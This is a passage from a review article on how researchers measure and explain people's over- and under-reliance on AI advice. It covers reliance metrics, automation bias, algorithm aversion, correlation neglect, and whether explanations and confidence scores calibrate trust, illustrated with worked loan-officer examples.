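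Discriminating does not make Ben more accurate than Ana here, because he rejects 5 of the AI's right answers and avoids 5 of its wrong ones. With a better AI, he would do worse than her. If the AI alone were right in 35 cases, the officers alone in 5, and both in 50, Ana would score 85, and Ben, with the same relative scores as before, could expect about 80. So a researcher can't tell from these two measures alone whether a person would do better to follow the AI every time.

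The measures also need a lot of data, because they use only a minority of cases. Ben's self-reliance score comes from only 10 of his 100 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.76. In an experiment with 20 questions per person, each participant would have about two such cases. Researchers can pool participants to estimate an average, but they can say little about any individual.

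### Separating how often people follow from how well they choose

The usual definition of over-reliance can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a third officer, Cara, switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 25 cases in which only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 5 of the 10 in which only she is right. She scores 75 but would have scored 80 by always following the AI, which suggests that she under-relies on it. Yet 15 of her 25 mistakes are wrong AI answers that she accepted and 10 are right ones that she rejected, so by the usual definition over-reliance is the bigger problem.

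In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found contradictions of this kind in published experiments and proposed a measure based on statistical decision theory. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The benchmark for judging these choices is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the answer with the higher expected score. The baseline is the expected score she could get without looking at individual cases, by always choosing the AI's answer or always choosing the person's, whichever is better overall.

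Reliance is at the appropriate level when a person follows the AI as often as the rational decision-maker would. Guo and colleagues also calculate the best score the rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this restricted score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the restricted score minus the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, so a total loss of 1 means the person has gained nothing over the baseline.

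For Ana and Ben the baseline is 80. If the files always showed who was right, the benchmark would be 90, because nobody is right in the remaining 10 cases. More realistically, the files might show only whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed. Of the 35 disagreements, 20 concern salaried applicants, and the AI is right about all of them. The other 15 concern self-employed applicants, and the officers are right about 10. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on salaried applicants and the officers on self-employed ones, and score 55 + 20 + 10 = 85. The table gives the losses in correct answers, before the division.

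| | Benchmark | Ana's reliance loss | Ana's discrimination loss | Ben's reliance loss | Ben's discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files show who is right | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Files show the kind of applicant | 85 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

In the top row, Ben follows the AI in 25 disagreements, which is the right number, but he should not have followed it in all of those 25. In the bottom row, the right number is 20, so he also follows it slightly too often.

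Ana's discrimination loss is zero because she follows every answer and never has to choose between cases, so it does not mean that she can spot the AI's mistakes. If she responded to her reliance loss by rejecting some answers at random, her score would fall, because the AI is right in most disagreements. Guo and colleagues accept that in practice a remedy for either loss will probably affect the other.

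Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help and did better than either could alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had kept explanations from improving the results further. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a better sense of its overall accuracy would not have helped them much.

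In another experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no interface could have produced much complementarity. A researcher could have found this out beforehand by calculating the two figures.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews. Researchers can assume the rational decision-maker knew the observed outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high, as in the top row of the table. Or they can group similar cases and find the best choice for each group, which may set it too low. The method affects how much the person is blamed. Ben's discrimination loss is 10 points by one benchmark and 3.3 by the other. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under both methods.

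### What participants need to know

Researchers can fairly hold people to a benchmark only if those people had the information to reach it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that many experiments do not provide that information. In their example study, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. A participant who takes one on a day that turns out dry may still have decided well. Researchers should ask whether it was the best choice given the forecast and the scoring, and they should have told the participant how the scoring worked.

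The same applies to the earlier officer who, unable to check, rightly turned down applicants with a 95% chance of repaying because defaults were so costly. A researcher who compared her decisions with the outcomes would count 19 out of 20 of these refusals as under-reliance. Relative AI reliance has the same weakness because it depends on which answers turned out to be right. Guo and colleagues' measure avoids it if the researcher includes the cost of defaults in the score.

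Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. Only 7 judged people by the same scoring rule that determined their pay. If participants have to guess what counts as a good decision, some will guess differently, and researchers may mistake their different goals for bias.

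When participants do have the information, researchers can look for the step where they go wrong. A loan officer might start with the wrong idea of how many applicants default, misread the score, give it too much or too little weight, or arrive at the right probability and then choose the wrong action. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking participants for their probabilities as well as their decisions, because researchers can learn little from a yes or no about which step failed.

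Hullman and colleagues defend such complete instructions against the objection that they make an experiment less realistic because nobody gives them to a real loan officer. They reply that real officers have their own goals and prior knowledge, which participants don't acquire by reading a vague task description. They do not rule out simpler experiments. A researcher who finds that people are more accurate with an AI than without it can say that the AI helped, but not that people used it badly.

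### How asking for an answer first changes the result

Switch fractions, relative reliance and Guo and colleagues' reliance level all depend on knowing what the person would have answered alone. Researchers usually ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, also did this and reports both the switch fraction and the relative measures.

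But asking people to answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes them think before they can follow the AI. Researchers who use it to measure reliance may therefore change how much people rely on the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends the practice, arguing that people who see the question and the advice together have less reason to engage with the task, which can produce "artificially high over-reliance rates". That is a good argument for studies of people who try a problem before consulting a chatbot. But if a bank's officers see the AI's score as soon as they open a file, the high rate may be realistic, and an experiment that makes them answer first may underestimate their over-reliance.

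In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that they followed the AI closer to the right number of times, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning that they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

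Repeated contact with an AI could also influence the first answers people give, before they see its advice, as von Felten and colleagues noticed in their study of disease diagnosis. Someone who has picked up an AI's habits will disagree with it less, so cases of over-reliance will look like independent agreement.

Researchers can avoid the problem by having participants answer every case alone before they use the AI, and return to the same cases later. They can also skip the first answers and record only which of the AI's answers people accept. Ben rejects 25% of the AI's wrong answers and about 6% of its right ones, so his sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9. This measure suits a workplace where people see the AI's answer right away, but it includes the 10 cases in which Ben would have made the same mistake without the AI.

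### What it would take to validate a method

To test a company's claim that its interface produces appropriate reliance, researchers would need tasks with known answers, including enough cases in which only the AI is right and many in which only the person is right. The benchmark would have to be well above the baseline, so that there is room for improvement. Participants would need to know how serious each kind of error is and have enough information to work out the best decision. The researchers would then have to show that participants became better at discriminating between correct and incorrect AI answers, not just that they followed the AI more or less often. If the interface is meant for people who see the AI's answer immediately, at least one group should use it that way.

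Researchers would also have to repeat the test on people doing their own jobs, for long enough for habits to form. Such studies are rare. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

The test is even harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice, and that an answer can be partly correct. A user may find a chatbot's argument convincing but not follow its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. The paper suggests comparing the user's drafts with the final text to see how much of the chatbot's wording remains, and recording how often users check the chatbot's sources.

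They also propose judging reliance by whether users achieve what they wanted, which would help where answers aren't simply right or wrong. But this measure has the same weakness as final accuracy, because a user who copies everything from a good chatbot will usually succeed. Another of their proposals, which is closer to what a supervisor needs, is to plant errors in the output and plot how often people rely on it against how often it is correct. People who can tell the difference will rely on the correct passages much more than on the faulty ones.

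Without an agreed measure, even a careful test may not settle whether a method works. For example, an interface might make people like Ben behave like Ana. Their accuracy would stay at 80%, their relative AI reliance would rise from 0.8 to 1, and their relative self-reliance would fall from 0.5 to 0. Researchers could report that the interface had no effect, eliminated under-reliance or stopped people from resisting bad advice, depending on which figure they chose. A reviewer could not combine these reports or use them to rank the interface against another. Researchers could reduce the problem by publishing the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer for every case, so that others can calculate whichever measure they need. Guo and colleagues could re-analyse the three earlier experiments only because the original teams gave them the data.

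## Why do people trust some AI too much and other AI too little?

A bank that knows how often its officers accept wrong scores from an AI model still has to find out why. An officer may have stopped checking closely because the model is usually right, or she may have had no opinion of her own to compare with a well-worded answer. She may reject a correct score because she remembers a mistake the model made or because she trusts her own judgement too much. A remedy for one of these causes can make another worse.

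### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are typical of complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it has been reliable, as the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did.

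A good record can lead people to trust an AI system too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some of this added trust is reasonable, because checking is less useful when errors are rare.

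Errors of commission can be very common even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

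This compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the readers would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below that level. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. That may be one reason the size of automation bias varies with the task and the interface, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports.

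### Trust that starts high

People don't need to see a good record before they rely on a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, who had been very unsure of the answer.

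Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. About 40% would have switched answers by guessing alone. The researchers base their conclusion on the fact that persuasion was about as high without feedback as after a perfect record, and did not rise from one conversation to the next.

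Students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as readily. A third experiment ended with a question that students had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded 38% of them to give up the right answer and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that chance could explain. With feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%.

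### Fluent and confident wording

Jones and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a bare message claiming that a particular answer was correct. This persuaded 17% of students to give up a correct answer, compared with 42% for the conversation. The conversation contained arguments as well as fluent prose, so we can't tell how much the wording alone contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent, confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely in medicine, but found no study that tested this directly.

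In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. About two thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

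Some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway, so the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence, because who had a chatbot and when it was wrong were both random. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those without (77.0% against 65.3%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

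Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer without working one out. They expected time pressure to encourage it. A 30-second limit made people less accurate, but they found no reliable sign that it changed how well people told right advice from wrong. Earlier research on time pressure and automation bias is also inconclusive, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

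### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

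In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In the third experiment in the table, unlike the second, the advice appeared automatically.

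| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once: unpaid group | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Payment explained once: paid group | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at each question: unpaid group | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Reminder at each question: paid group | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice: unpaid group | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
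| Automatic advice: paid group | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

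Payment helped people who had AI. They asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the experiment with reminders) and gave more correct answers. But under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and their answers were right far less often than that. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without AI, although they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

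Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing it was wrong. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right about most things has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know" once it is available, and newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The experiments show that people trusted this AI far more than it deserved. It is unknown whether they would decline to answer as rarely if the AI were usually right, in which case declining less might be an improvement.

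### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

Researchers first worried that people trusted algorithms too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Participants in their experiments watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose forecasts to bet on. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes their finding that this happened even in a task where the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the model's.

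People may trust AI too little because they expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how someone with this expectation takes a single error as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate, but blames a person's error on circumstances. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people also assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. People were more willing to take an algorithm's advice when the researchers emphasised that it could learn.

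People can also be averse to an algorithm without seeing it make an error. *Blame the Machine?* describes an experiment in which 130 graduate business students discounted a stock forecast much more steeply when it was labeled as an algorithm's than when the same forecast was labeled as a person's.

Authors disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only for rejecting an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Only the first is clearly under-trust, because it can be sensible to refuse advice from a system that might be worse.

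Recent results with chatbots differ from those of 2015. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, students followed a chatbot 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time, and a good record helped the chatbot more than the human. The human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't mean that people prefer a chatbot to an expert. But it fits the conclusion of *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* that resistance to AI advice is "neither universal nor stable". People also have to see an error to be put off by it. When Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't reduce participants' reliance on the chatbot.

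### Overconfidence and accountability

People who are sure of their own answer take less advice, whoever gives it. In the experiment without feedback, the odds that a student would switch answers fell by about a quarter for each additional 10 points of confidence. The students' confidence was a poor reason not to switch, because they rated it at 64 out of 100 on average but got 49% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

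Experts can have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether the AI was right or wrong, and were more likely to change to an incorrect decision. Yet among the radiologists in Dratsch's study, the very experienced were best at resisting wrong advice. Trusting their own judgement helps people reject an AI's wrong advice, but also makes them reject some of its correct advice.

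When an AI is strong, relying on it too little can lead to worse decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians used a language model. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI improved physicians' performance, but physicians with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

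Accountability can make people rely on AI more or less, depending on what they are accountable for. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people who were accountable for accuracy followed fewer wrong recommendations. But accountability for only one kind of error encourages the other, as with the officer whose bank blames her only for defaults. Such one-sided blame may be common. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal.

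### How one person makes both errors

The causes of over-trust and under-trust don't cancel out, because they affect different cases. Jones and colleagues first had students discuss with a chatbot questions they had answered with about 90% confidence, half of them incorrectly. When the chatbot disagreed in these first conversations, it persuaded 57% of the students who were right to give up their answer. Of the students who were wrong, 16% kept their answer even though the chatbot argued for the correct one.

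Kahn and colleagues looked for both errors in a military task. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Everyone gave a first answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the others 9.0%. The two groups had nearly the same average score on a trust questionnaire, so general trust in AI doesn't explain the difference.

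Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the others in 45.1%. They conclude that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other. These figures are probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds. About 44% of these, or 519, came with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it hasn't rejected its advice. The conclusion may still be right, but these figures support it only weakly.

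### Counting the same evidence twice

Even someone with no bias for or against AI can give its advice the wrong weight. Suppose a loan officer finds three clues in an applicant's file. Two favour the loan and count +1 each, and the third is against it and counts −1.5. The total is +0.5, so she should lend. An AI that has picked up only the bad clue advises against the loan, with a score of −1.5. The advice adds no new information, but if she treats it as separate evidence, her total falls to −1 and she refuses the loan. If she gives the advice a quarter of its weight, her total is +0.125 and she still makes the right decision.

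This double-counting is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) identifies when it does harm.

In their model, a worker chooses between two possible answers. Each clue has a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it favours one answer over the other, like the points in the loan example. The worker's clues add up to ℓ_H and the AI's to ℓ_A. She decides by the sign of

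w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A,

where w_H and w_A are the weights she gives to each. The right weights depend on the overlap λ, the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Her behaviour depends on two more quantities. Awareness, α, is how much of the overlap she allows for, from none (0) to all of it (1). Trust, β, multiplies the weight she would otherwise give the AI, so β = 1 means no discount. A rational worker has α = 1 and β = 1. One who ignores the overlap completely has α = 0 and simply adds ℓ_H + βℓ_A.

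A worker of this last kind can do worse with an AI than without it. Kong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak AI will harm her whenever

λ > 1 − β/2.

An AI can harm a worker who fully trusts it once she already has more than half of its clues, or more than three quarters if she only half trusts it (β = 0.5). At an overlap of 90%, the AI harms the fully trusting worker if its evidence is less than 80% as informative as hers, but harms the half-trusting worker only if it is less than 60% as informative. Under-trust reduces the weight of the clues she counts twice, although she still misjudges the overlap.

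When the AI is strong, the same discount makes the worker less accurate. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the fully trusting worker with AI once its evidence is 1.62 times as informative as hers. For the half-trusting worker, the threshold is 1.41 times. The best level of trust for someone who double-counts therefore depends on how good the AI is and how much evidence it shares with her, and may be below 1.

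Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Help from AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but people still gave the AI's information only 28.5% of the rational weight. At that weight, they would treat an answer with a 95% chance of being right as if it had about a 70% chance. The estimate relies on how often each AI got a question right over repeated attempts. Participants couldn't see this, so some of the apparent distrust may come from not knowing which answers were reliable.

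How much this under-trust reduced accuracy depended on the AI. People working with GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they followed its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose the answer more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, and its overall accuracy was 87.7%. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than people were, probably because people could read the model's reasoning, which the rule didn't have access to.

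ChatBench gives little support to the idea that under-trust protects people from counting the same evidence twice. The estimated overlap between a person's evidence and the AI's was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far below the 50% at which double-counting could leave even a fully trusting worker worse off than working alone. The data also rule out that people ignored this overlap completely. The protective effect is a prediction of the theoretical model, and it might matter where people and AI draw on much the same evidence, such as when both read the same file.

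### Why a general push cannot correct both errors

Shaw and Nave's participants followed about 93 of every 100 correct answers the chatbot gave them and about 80 of every 100 wrong ones. If a warning to be more careful with AI had made them reject a tenth of the answers they would have followed, without helping them choose which, they would have followed about 8 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer correct ones. If encouragement to trust the chatbot had made them follow half of the answers they would have rejected, they would have followed about 4 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones.

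Neither push can reduce both errors, because a message about AI in general gives people no way to tell which answers are wrong.

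## Does telling people more about the AI calibrate their trust?

Unlike a general message, information about a particular answer might help a supervisor recognize when that answer is wrong. Designers have mostly tried showing an explanation of the answer, the AI's confidence in it, or the AI's past accuracy.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let the supervisor judge the AI's reasons as well as its answer. Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a low score and the explanation lists three missed payments. If the loan officer sees that the payments belong to another customer with the same name, she knows to reject the score. Older tools highlight the parts of the input that most affected the answer, while language models write their explanations in prose.

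*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reports an early experiment with law-school admission questions, in which the AI's advice helped participants but adding explanations did not help them further. According to the paper, most participants used the AI's recommendation as a starting point or to double-check their own answer. An AI that gets a question wrong can usually still produce an argument for its answer, and a reader who finds the argument convincing is worse off than one who never saw it.

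A more hopeful result came in 2023, when Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites both studies and describes the findings on explanations as conflicting.

In the loan example, whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes. At an effort of 0.3, a check was not worthwhile once the model was right 99% of the time. Suppose an explanation points the officer to the one line in the accounts that matters, and this cuts the effort to 0.1. Her average loss per score, including effort, is then 0.21 if she checks and 0.30 if she accepts the score unread, so she should check every score. An explanation that she can't compare with anything saves her no effort, and it may make her check worse if she reads the argument instead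 of the accounts.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested explanations on two very different tasks. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a three-by-three grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI's answer. They could change their own answer after each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

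Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 people. One used the same kind of puzzle, and the other used logic questions from the law-school admission test. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI got four of them wrong. Cohen and colleagues counted a "recovery" when the AI was wrong and the person still answered correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
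|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The first version of the paper concluded from the puzzles that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors". The revised version is more cautious. It has a new title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which doesn't mention persuasion, and it reports a p-value of .055 for the difference between 16.2% and 37.5%, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The two groups also saw output from different models.

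Even a reliable difference would not prove that the explanations did harm, because the probabilities may have helped. The probabilities covered every option, so people who doubted the AI's first choice could take its second. People who saw explanations were slightly more accurate (57.0%) than a group that saw only the AI's answer (53.5%).

On the logic questions, the AI-written explanations did best on every measure. People who read them were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. Each group had 20 people, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably a misprint, so the recovery result especially needs confirming.

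Cohen and colleagues think the tasks differ because a reader has to turn a written description of shapes back into a picture, while a written argument is already in the same form as a logic question. This fits the finding of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since comparing each step of an argument with the text of the question takes less effort than solving the question from scratch. But the experiments didn't measure how much effort people put into checking, so this is only a plausible reading of the results.

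Explanations don't seem to help just because they and the task are both in words. In a study described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators screened real entries to an MIT Solve competition for social projects. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made them follow the recommendations more often and less likely to challenge wrong advice, but didn't improve their decisions further. Perhaps this is because people can't check a judgement about how promising a project is step by step, as they can a logical argument.

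Explanations may also help people judge their own accuracy without improving their decisions. Digital Health Insights reports on a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with an AI's prediction and explanation, and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with explanations, the clinicians' confidence better matched whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

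The wider evidence is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of interventions of all kinds, including explanations. Seven studies found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect, and six found no explicit effect.

### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score is a number attached to a single answer, such as "90% sure". It is calibrated if about 90% of the answers with that score are right. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a set of scores falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. If half of a model's answers have a score of 90% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have a score of 60% and are right 50% of the time, the gaps are 20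 and 10 points and the error is 15 points.

Calibration matters because a supervisor will compare the model's confidence score with her acceptance threshold. The loan officer's threshold was 96.8%, because a default costs 30 times as much as a lost customer. Suppose the model gives a score of 98% to loan approvals that are right only 90% of the time. If she can't check them, she will accept them at an average cost of 3.0 lost customers each, when rejecting them would have cost 0.9.

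A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between answers, like the loan model's 70% for every applicant. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor separation, because a user who learns that every score is 20 points too high can subtract 20. A user can't make a similar correction when scores are equally high on right and wrong answers.

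### What models know and what people think they know

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities contain usable information about the model's accuracy, but users don't normally see them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with people's estimates of the chance that the model was right. The 122 participants each judged 40 answers, shown with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

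The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. In signal detection terms, assuming bell curves of equal width, that is a sensitivity (d′) of about 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the people. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who judged the models by their usual performance would have guessed too high, so the overestimate may be smaller on everyday questions.

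A second experiment with 179 people varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer much less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of certainty).

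Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the wording did match. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation, because every participant had seen a mixture of matching and mismatched wording. People who used a model with reliable wording for weeks might learn to interpret the wording better than these participants did, or might stop noticing it.

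People can know that an answer is doubtful and still not have a better one. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. With better-matched wording, they would have known which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to answer most of these questions themselves. A supervisor who can look things up or ask a colleague has more to gain from the same warning.

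### Uncertainty in words and pictures

By default, language models' wording does not match their confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested a range of models and found that they often gave very decisive answers even when they were highly uncertain. Prompting the models to express uncertainty where appropriate helped, but even with the best prompts, their answers were often too decisive or too tentative for their level of confidence.

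Wording can change what people do as well as what they believe. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with access to a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. The paper attributes the improvement to people following fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. General scepticism could produce the same gain, so the result doesn't show that people got better at choosing which answers to reject.

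Numbers are more precise than words. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises research from before language models in which percentages improved both performance and the calibration of trust. It also cites evidence that people find percentages hard to interpret and act on.

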